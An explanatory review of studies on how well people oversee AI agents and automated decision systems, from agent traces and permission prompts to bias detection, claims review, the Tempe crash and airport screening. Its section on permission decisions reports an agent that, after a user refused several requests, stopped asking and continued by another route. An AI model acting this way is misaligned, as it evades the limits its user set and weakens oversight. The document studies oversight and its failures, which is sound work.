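Many agents produce a record of their steps, called a trace, so that a person can check the work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Its trace combines written descriptions of each action with screenshots.

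The first study gave people three jobs to supervise at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The people and the agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong. In six of the 12 aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the pizza job, one person read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket contained two.

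Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and tried those. They were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, with a list of assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. But each display came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were.

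People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one step badly. The accounts clerk could be misled in the same way by a log that reads "received new bank details, updated supplier record, queued payment", because a fraudulent change of bank details would produce the same entries as a genuine one.

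For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
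| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people about 15 per cent faster at finding errors, but it did not help them find more. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the original display, far too few to establish an improvement.

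People were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The checklist's green ticks may be partly responsible. The checklist was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a tick whenever the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A tester who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the redesign a success.

With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, so the displays may have mattered less to them than they would to a busy reviewer. Several participants said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday use.

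### Influence on choices with no right answer

Planted errors can't test an overseer's independence when the evidence supports more than one choice. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

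Each analyst used Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had helped farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts did not know about, determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

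They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. To measure influence, the researchers compared how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative:

influence = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

An overseer who ignored the agent would score zero, and one who always followed it would score 100. The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points, and this was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four choices of method alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly through the steps that led to it.

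When the analysts explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half said the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Their accounts therefore did not reveal the agent's influence, which is a problem for oversight. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since either option was reasonable and the analysts may have found its arguments convincing.

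Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the session lasted only about an hour and concerned a fictional farming cooperative. Analysts who knew the organisation might have had stronger views. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

A developer could use the same method to test a recruiter who reviews an AI system's shortlist. The system would recommend one of two equally qualified candidates at random, and the developer would count how often the recruiter agreed. The candidates would have to be fictional, because otherwise a random recommendation could affect who got an interview.

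## Experiments with people reviewing automated decisions

Caseworkers, loan officers and judges increasingly make decisions about people after seeing a computer's recommendation. Checking these recommendations differs from checking an AI agent's commands because the reviewer may never learn the correct answer. An accounts clerk eventually finds out that a bank account belonged to a fraudster, but a loan officer who refuses an applicant can't find out whether that person would have repaid. Two competent judges may also disagree about what sentence is fair. The error may be a pattern that nobody could identify from a single file, such as treating women worse than men.

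### Errors that appear only in the totals

Suppose a hiring system shortlists 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. Every rejected woman's file may contain a plausible reason for rejection, such as a short work history. A recruiter who reviews 20 men and 20 women would typically see 12 men and 9 women shortlisted, a gap that could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the numbers would be 120 and 90, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 times. Someone who sees the company's totals can therefore detect a pattern that a careful recruiter can't detect from 40 files.

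Even the totals may not show whether the system is unfair. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women meet the job's requirements, and the system shortlists exactly those people, so it has made no errors by that standard. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, and here the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A recruiter who objects to the shortlist has therefore caught an error if judged by the four-fifths rule, but raised a false alarm if judged by the job's requirements.

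*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a person has to know what the unbiased outcome would be to judge whether a decision is biased. It also asks whether an overseer at the company using a system would have to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness.

### Detecting unfairness as a signal

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight, treating both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors that the overseer has to detect. Performance depends on the overseer's sensitivity and on their threshold for reporting an error. The theory applies directly to inaccuracy, since a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't. To apply it to unfairness, the tester first has to choose a standard for deciding which outputs are unfair.

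Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both how well a reviewer recognizes bad decisions and how often the reviewer acts on them, but the two problems need different remedies. A recruiter who can't tell which rejections are unfair may need more information about the applicants, while one who can tell but stays silent because her manager dislikes delays needs a different manager or a different rule.

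Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured both quantities for gender discrimination. In their first experiment, 247 people reviewed 256 decisions about pay rises, supposedly made by a panel of supervisors. Each employee had three performance scores and deserved a rise if the average was above 3.5. Participants learned this rule from examples until they could correctly predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then also saw employees' names and portraits, and flagged decisions that might be biased. The panel refused rises to half the women who deserved one and gave rises to half the men who didn't, so a quarter of its decisions were unjust.

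The average d' was 1.66, which, together with the average threshold, implies that a typical participant caught about 75 per cent of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the just ones. That is a good result, but participants had just practised the exact rule and needed only three numbers to apply it.

They were also more willing to flag refusals than rises. Their thresholds differed by about half a standard deviation, which implies catching roughly 83 per cent of unjust refusals but only 66 per cent of undeserved rises. The difference was less than half as large when the researchers repeated the experiment. People who review a hiring system may likewise scrutinise the applicants it rejects and overlook the unqualified ones it favours, even though each unqualified applicant who is hired takes a place from someone else.

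In a second experiment, some participants saw the reverse pattern, with the panel refusing deserving men and favouring undeserving women equally often. Afterwards, participants rated how often the panel had unjustly refused each group, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). The ratings for women and men differed by 1.23 points when women were the victims, but by only 0.43 when men were. Participants noticed the direction of the unfamiliar pattern but greatly underestimated its strength. A tester who plants only the kind of discrimination that people expect will probably overestimate how well people detect other kinds.

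### Whether reviewers correct a discriminatory system

Jakob and colleagues asked people to look for bias in other people's decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, instead studied professionals doing an ordinary job with advice from a computer. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. They used the results to build systems that predicted performance from personal details. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

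Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, some with the fair system and some with the generic one. The researchers told those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems about equally, so the warning appears to have had little effect. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the system graded that applicant clearly higher. The advice still changed who they chose, which a measure of how often they followed it would have missed. Participants who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The generic system also led participants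 to discriminate against Italians.

Participants had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. In the researchers' checks, the generic system was more accurate than the other (about 91 per cent against 85). In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice. The results may therefore reflect their incentives as much as their ability to recognise discrimination.

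EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That is a reasonable conclusion about reviewers with this pay scheme and no training in when to overrule the system. An employer who wants reviewers to correct discrimination would have to tell them to do it and test them under a pay scheme that doesn't penalise them for it.

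### Judging before and after seeing the output

A reviewer who sees the AI system's recommendation first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people do better if they commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

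Half the participants gave their own judgement and then saw the assessment, which they could confirm or change. The others confirmed or changed the assessment before giving their own judgement.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's wrong assessment | 43% | 34% |
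| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the assessment. The remaining difference, 43 against 34 per cent, was not statistically significant. Judging first also meant losing the AI's help when it was right.

Of the 150 people, 25 accepted the wrong assessment, 58 changed it to the right answer, and 67 settled on "medium". A company that counted overrides would record that 83 per cent of reviewers had resisted the error, although only 39 per cent had corrected it.

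In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. In the cases where the AI was right, the order made no significant difference. But when people had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, only about 30 per cent of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

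Other experiments suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also improve the final decision. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction and then revised their own were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or not at all. The results may differ because Agudo and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, whereas an average over all cases also includes the benefit of good advice.

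People making medical decisions can do worse with a wrong recommendation than with no recommendation. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9 per cent when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

Agudo and colleagues propose that a person should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion, and that somebody else should settle any disagreement. This stops the person from revising their first judgement after seeing the AI's output, but it saves little labour because they still have to work through every case. A test should still record each reviewer's judgement before and after they see the output, even if the company won't do so later, because the difference shows how much the output influenced them and in which direction.

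### Whether people learn to disregard poor recommendations

Reviewers might improve as they learn a system's weaknesses. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, tested this by asking participants to estimate the number of dots in a picture, a task with a definite answer. In each of 16 rounds, participants made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up that count to the whole picture. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimate was always far too low.

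The researchers divided 1,263 people into four groups. The first received only the estimates. The second also saw which areas the algorithm had counted and read how it worked. The third learned the true number after each round, and the fourth got both the explanation and the true number.

The explanation made people rely less on the algorithm, but it didn't make their guesses more accurate and may have made them worse. Learning the true number also reduced reliance, but made the guesses more accurate. People who received both were about as accurate as people who received neither.

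People can know that an estimate is too low without knowing the right number. When they had neither the explanation nor the true numbers, their own guesses were so poor that relying more on the faulty algorithm would have helped them in 14 of the 16 rounds. With the true numbers, their own guesses were better than the algorithm's in 14 rounds. A tester therefore has to measure whether the final decisions are better, because people can rely less on a bad system without making better decisions.

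Another 302 people got both kinds of help. In every other round, the dots in their pictures were evenly spread, which made the algorithm accurate, and people followed it more closely in those rounds. People can therefore learn when to trust a system, at least when its failures have a visible cause and people find out the correct answer within seconds.

These results are more encouraging than some accounts of them. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that people in its setting could not verify the algorithm's quality. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which seems to describe the same experiment, reported that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. That description fits the group that received only the explanation, but not the group that learned the true numbers.

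Biermann and colleagues note that the proposed version of Article 14 of the EU AI Act covered training and explanation but did not mention feedback. Feedback is also hard to give in many of the roles the article covers. A bank learns which of its borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Loan officers given this feedback would hear about their bad approvals but never their bad refusals, and would probably become too strict. Test cases with known answers could provide the missing feedback, but the dot experiment can't show how well this would work for rare errors, because the algorithm was wrong in every round for the four main groups. In the visual search experiments, feedback on rare targets made people less willing to report them.

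### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, one of the researchers in the 2019 study of defendants, makes the best-known criticism of oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the assumption that people can do the required tasks, such as recognising and overruling a bad recommendation. He argues that the evidence suggests people generally can't. They follow poor advice, override good advice, and don't reliably improve when given an explanation.

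Green then argues that such rules can do harm. If a government agency can answer every objection to a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, it has less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm. The public gets a false sense of security, and the reviewer gets the blame when something goes wrong. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that "just including a human is unlikely to prevent" wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

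The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a case he cites himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the score did not reflect. Participants in the hiring experiment, by contrast, saw only the details the system had already used.

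In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people outperformed the AI on their own, and worse where the AI outperformed them. This supports Green's doubts about having a person check a system that is already better at the task, but not doubts about every reviewer.

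Defenders of oversight can also object that reviewers don't always defer to automated advice. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that decision aids have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who mostly ignore a tool avoid its errors but gain little from its good advice. The finding also doesn't show that the recommendations they reject are the bad ones.

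Green would allow oversight that an agency has shown to work, so much of the remaining disagreement is about who should provide the evidence and at what cost. The Parliament Magazine article calls for compulsory randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems. Johann Laux, who studies oversight law, explained in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that testing overseers is slow and expensive. A company can easily confirm that it gave its overseer two pages of instructions, but it has to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work.

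The experiments support Green's demand for evidence better than they support a general claim that people can't do the job. They also provide little evidence about current AI. The dot experiment took place in 2021, the hiring experiment used a simple statistical model in 2023, and the AI in the criminal cases was fictional. None of these systems could argue for its recommendation in fluent prose, as the coding agent did with the professional analysts.

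### Building cases with known answers

These experiments show three ways to construct cases that a tester can score. Jakob and colleagues used a fixed rule, so every decision was right or wrong by definition. Agudo and colleagues chose witness statements that other people had rated as pointing clearly to guilt or innocence. Gaudeul and colleagues had the applicants do the task beforehand, so the researchers knew how each applicant had performed. A tester can also start with a sound recommendation and corrupt one input, for example by giving a loan applicant somebody else's income.

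Test cases built from a rule may not measure what a human reviewer adds. The three scores fully determined the correct pay decisions, so a spreadsheet could have checked them perfectly. The screeners in Allegheny County were useful because they had information that the algorithm lacked. A realistic test of a loan officer should therefore include some files with a relevant fact that the system doesn't use, such as a hospital letter explaining three missed payments. Several experienced officers should agree beforehand, without seeing the system's output, that the fact changes the decision.

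To test whether reviewers notice a pattern, the tester has to spread it over many files and ask reviewers about each file and, at the end, about the pattern. Some reviewers should get files with no pattern, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether reviewers who report one detected it or are generally suspicious of computers.

### What to measure when nobody knows the answer

Many decisions can't be checked against a rule, a panel or a later outcome, but the tester can still find out what influences the reviewers. If two groups of reviewers get the same file, with a woman's name for one group and a man's for the other, any reliable difference in their decisions is due to the name. Randomising the recommendation, as in the trial with the analysts, shows how strongly the system influences them. Giving one file to several people independently shows how much the result depends on who reviews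 it, although agreement between them doesn't rule out a prejudice they all share.

Some reviewers should also decide without the system. Without the group that did so, the hiring experiment would not have shown that the professionals already favoured women, or how far the generic system had shifted their decisions.

Paired files can also show whether review reduces unfairness. Suppose a credit system approves 70 per cent of the files with a man's name and 50 per cent of the same files with a woman's name. If the approval rates after review are 70 and 60 per cent, the reviewers have halved the gap. If the rates are 80 and 60 per cent, the reviewers have overturned twice as many refusals as in the first case, but the gap is still 20 points.

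## Logs, field studies and accident reports from systems in use

When people oversee a system as part of their normal work, its logs record far more decisions than any experiment could, and those decisions have real consequences. But a log usually records what the overseer decided, not whether the decision was right, so figures from real use are easy to misread.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

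Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because even a careful reviewer approves almost everything when errors are rare. The experiment in which 1,053 testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands is better evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

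Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have a reason. This is thirteen times the rate at which they reject commands, but it doesn't mean that they check plans thirteen times as carefully. Most commands are routine, whereas users can dislike a plan for many harmless reasons, such as its choice of tool, and may reject it only to ask for a revision.

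A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Nobody approves individual commands in these sessions, and the 97 per cent figure doesn't cover them. Some of these users may be working in an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. Even when prompts are on, many commands run without one, because about half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that allow it. Most of these rules are very broad, such as those allowing any Python program, which could do almost anything.

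A company that relies on people to approve an AI system's commands should count how many commands reach a person. If 600 of every 1,000 run without an approval prompt, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors in the other 400 will stop only 32 per cent of all errors, assuming that errors are equally common in both groups.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged. For example, if each mode had 1,000 sessions,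 five of them harmful, the system might flag all five in each mode, plus 75 harmless sessions with manual approval and 195 with the automated check. The rates would then be 6.3 and 2.5 per cent, although both modes were equally safe.

### How developers describe their own oversight

Logs don't record why people approve something, so researchers have also interviewed them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started, when they set limits, such as files it must never delete, broke the job into small pieces and worked out a plan with the agent. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, so a test of how quickly they notice a problem on a live screen would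 measure something they seldom do.

The developers used four shortcuts in their reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought it looked right, and released it. Relying on tests is also risky, as the experiment with silent defects showed.

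Reviews also took more than one reading, because whenever the agent corrected a mistake, the developers felt they had to reread all the code in case the agent had changed something else. A planner who estimates handling time from one reading will therefore underestimate the workload. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. People whose agents run for hours may need to watch them more closely.

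Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied permission decisions in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they are, and their answers depend on how the question is asked, since 70 per cent said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions.

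About three-quarters said they are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they are more careful with unexpected requests. Players in the browser game also caught obviously destructive commands more often than subtler ones.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. A permission system that learned from those hurried approvals would turn them into standing permission. Refusals are also ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route stayed within the limits they had tried to set, and a log would have recorded only the refusals.

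The researchers also cite an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent for Claude Code. If the figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject has fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer unsuitable requests.

### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed eight tutors through a three-month university statistics course. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to comment on at least five of its conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

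The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once, in week 9, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. Despite the practice, only one of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery between weeks 5 and 9.

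The tutors also lacked a common standard for judging the assistant's behavior. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Somebody would have had to decide how the assistant should behave, for example how much of the answer a hint may give away, before a tester could calculate a meaningful catch rate.

In week 9 the researchers also changed the interface. Tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues, but they still didn't know whether their work mattered, which a better interface can't fix if nobody acts on the comments.

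The study found a weakness that a one-day test would probably have missed, because the workload was acceptable and the tutors lost interest only gradually. It didn't measure how many faults the tutors caught, so it can't show that boredom made them miss more. An employer could reduce the risk of overseers losing interest by regularly telling them what has changed because of their comments.

### Insurance claims cleared in seconds

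Logged times can show that a review was too short to be done properly. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on claims reviews at Cigna, a large US health insurer. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

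Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Cigna members later sued in California over the reviews, according to The Hospitalist.

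Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, the doctors can have added very little judgement about individual patients. The review time doesn't show that the doctors were careless or how many refusals were wrong, because the algorithm may often have been right. Former employees said the system showed the doctors no patient records, and Cigna sent the doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. Even more conscientious doctors would have needed a different process to judge individual cases.

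Appeals are also a poor guide to the error rate. One patient, a doctor, challenged the refusal of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer found seven months after the test that it had been necessary. But Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If 1,000 of 10,000 refusals were wrong and 5 per cent of those 1,000 patients appealed successfully, the insurer would record 50 reversals, an apparent error rate of 0.5 per cent when the true rate was 10 per cent.

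### The safety operator in the Tempe crash

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct second by second how a person performed an oversight role. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence.

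| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, but never recognises her as one or predicts her path |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time with full braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

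An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The task was therefore feasible, but the margin was small. Drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, and most of them received a request to take over.

The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Nothing in her employment record, which looked good, measured whether she watched the road. She had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode, received no reprimands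 and recently earned a performance reward.

When the operator started training, each Uber test car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. Uber said this allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a second person who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

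The cars had cameras facing the operators, and Uber said that managers checked recordings at random. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it kept records only when managers found a violation, and it could not document how often they looked. Without the number of recordings checked, nobody could estimate how common phone use was.

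Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. A supervisor who viewed ten random moments from her last drive would have had a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of seeing her looking down at least once, and on average would have seen it in three or four of the ten.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The crash shows the danger of making a person the only protection against a fault. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal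 sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. One crash can't show how often other operators looked away without consequence, or how many collisions they prevented.

When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on and put two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

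### Planted images in airport screening

Airports can measure screeners' catch rates during normal work. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the picture of a passenger's bag. The airport then counts how many of these planted items each screener reports.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results for each screener and using a large, representative set of items. It also recommends allowing for what makes each image difficult, such as the angle of the item and the clutter around it. Otherwise a screener who happens to be shown knives edge-on will look worse than a colleague who is shown pistols from the side.

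At one European airport, researchers analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average catch rate was below 90 per cent. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a measure separates better from worse performers. When nearly everybody catches nearly everything, there is little difference left to measure. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of images:

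new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is the new number of images divided by the current number. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 would give 0.82, but 20 would give only 0.32. If accounts clerks varied as much as these screeners, a company that planted three frauds a day would need about 33 working days to assess each clerk with a reliability of 0.7. It could estimate the team's average catch rate much sooner by combining everyone's results.

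The scores also predicted the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the planted images measure a real skill. But the same screeners can do best on both tests even if everyone catches fewer real items than planted ones. Planted images can look artificial, which may make them easier to spot. In another study, screeners rated 24 per cent of a sample as having visible flaws and 26 per cent as unrealistic. A planted payment fraud could similarly be easy to spot if the supplier had no earlier invoices. The airport also needs to know how often screeners stop harmless bags.

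Planted images can also show how detection changes during a shift. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study at working checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. A single time limit may therefore be too long when checkpoints are busy and shorter than necessary when they are quiet.

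### How skill and attention change over months

People may also get worse at oversight the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators practise less as the system does more, which leaves them less prepared for the rare failure that requires skill. An accounts clerk who no longer checks suppliers herself may forget what a suspicious change of bank details looks like, and a new clerk may never learn.

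According to Mitchell and colleagues, the design of AI agents makes this worse, because agents produce more material than people can follow and ask for one approval after another, so people stop reading closely. If a developer then trains the next version on those approvals, the training may reward whatever tired people accept most readily, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. People would then be even less likely to review the new version's work carefully, and their approvals would be even worse training data.

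This feedback loop is plausible but unproven. Much of the evidence for the loss of skill comes from older kinds of automation, self-reports and studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model. Many practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful, which suggests less attention but not necessarily less skill. None of the three field studies of people overseeing AI tracked catch rates over months.

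One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user only has to assess results, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan with many steps and authorise actions. They also say agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people can't adapt. Participants in the experiment with silent defects caught more of them after seeing their earlier results, although practice may explain some of the gain. Whether overseers improve or decline may depend largely on whether they find out what they missed.

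A company can test whether its overseers are losing attention or skill. Every few months, it could plant errors in their normal work and then, in a separate session, ask the same people to look for similar errors. If they find fewer than before only in normal work, they can still recognise the errors but have stopped looking closely, and shorter shifts or a change of task might help. If they also find fewer when asked to look, they probably need regular practice at doing the work without AI.

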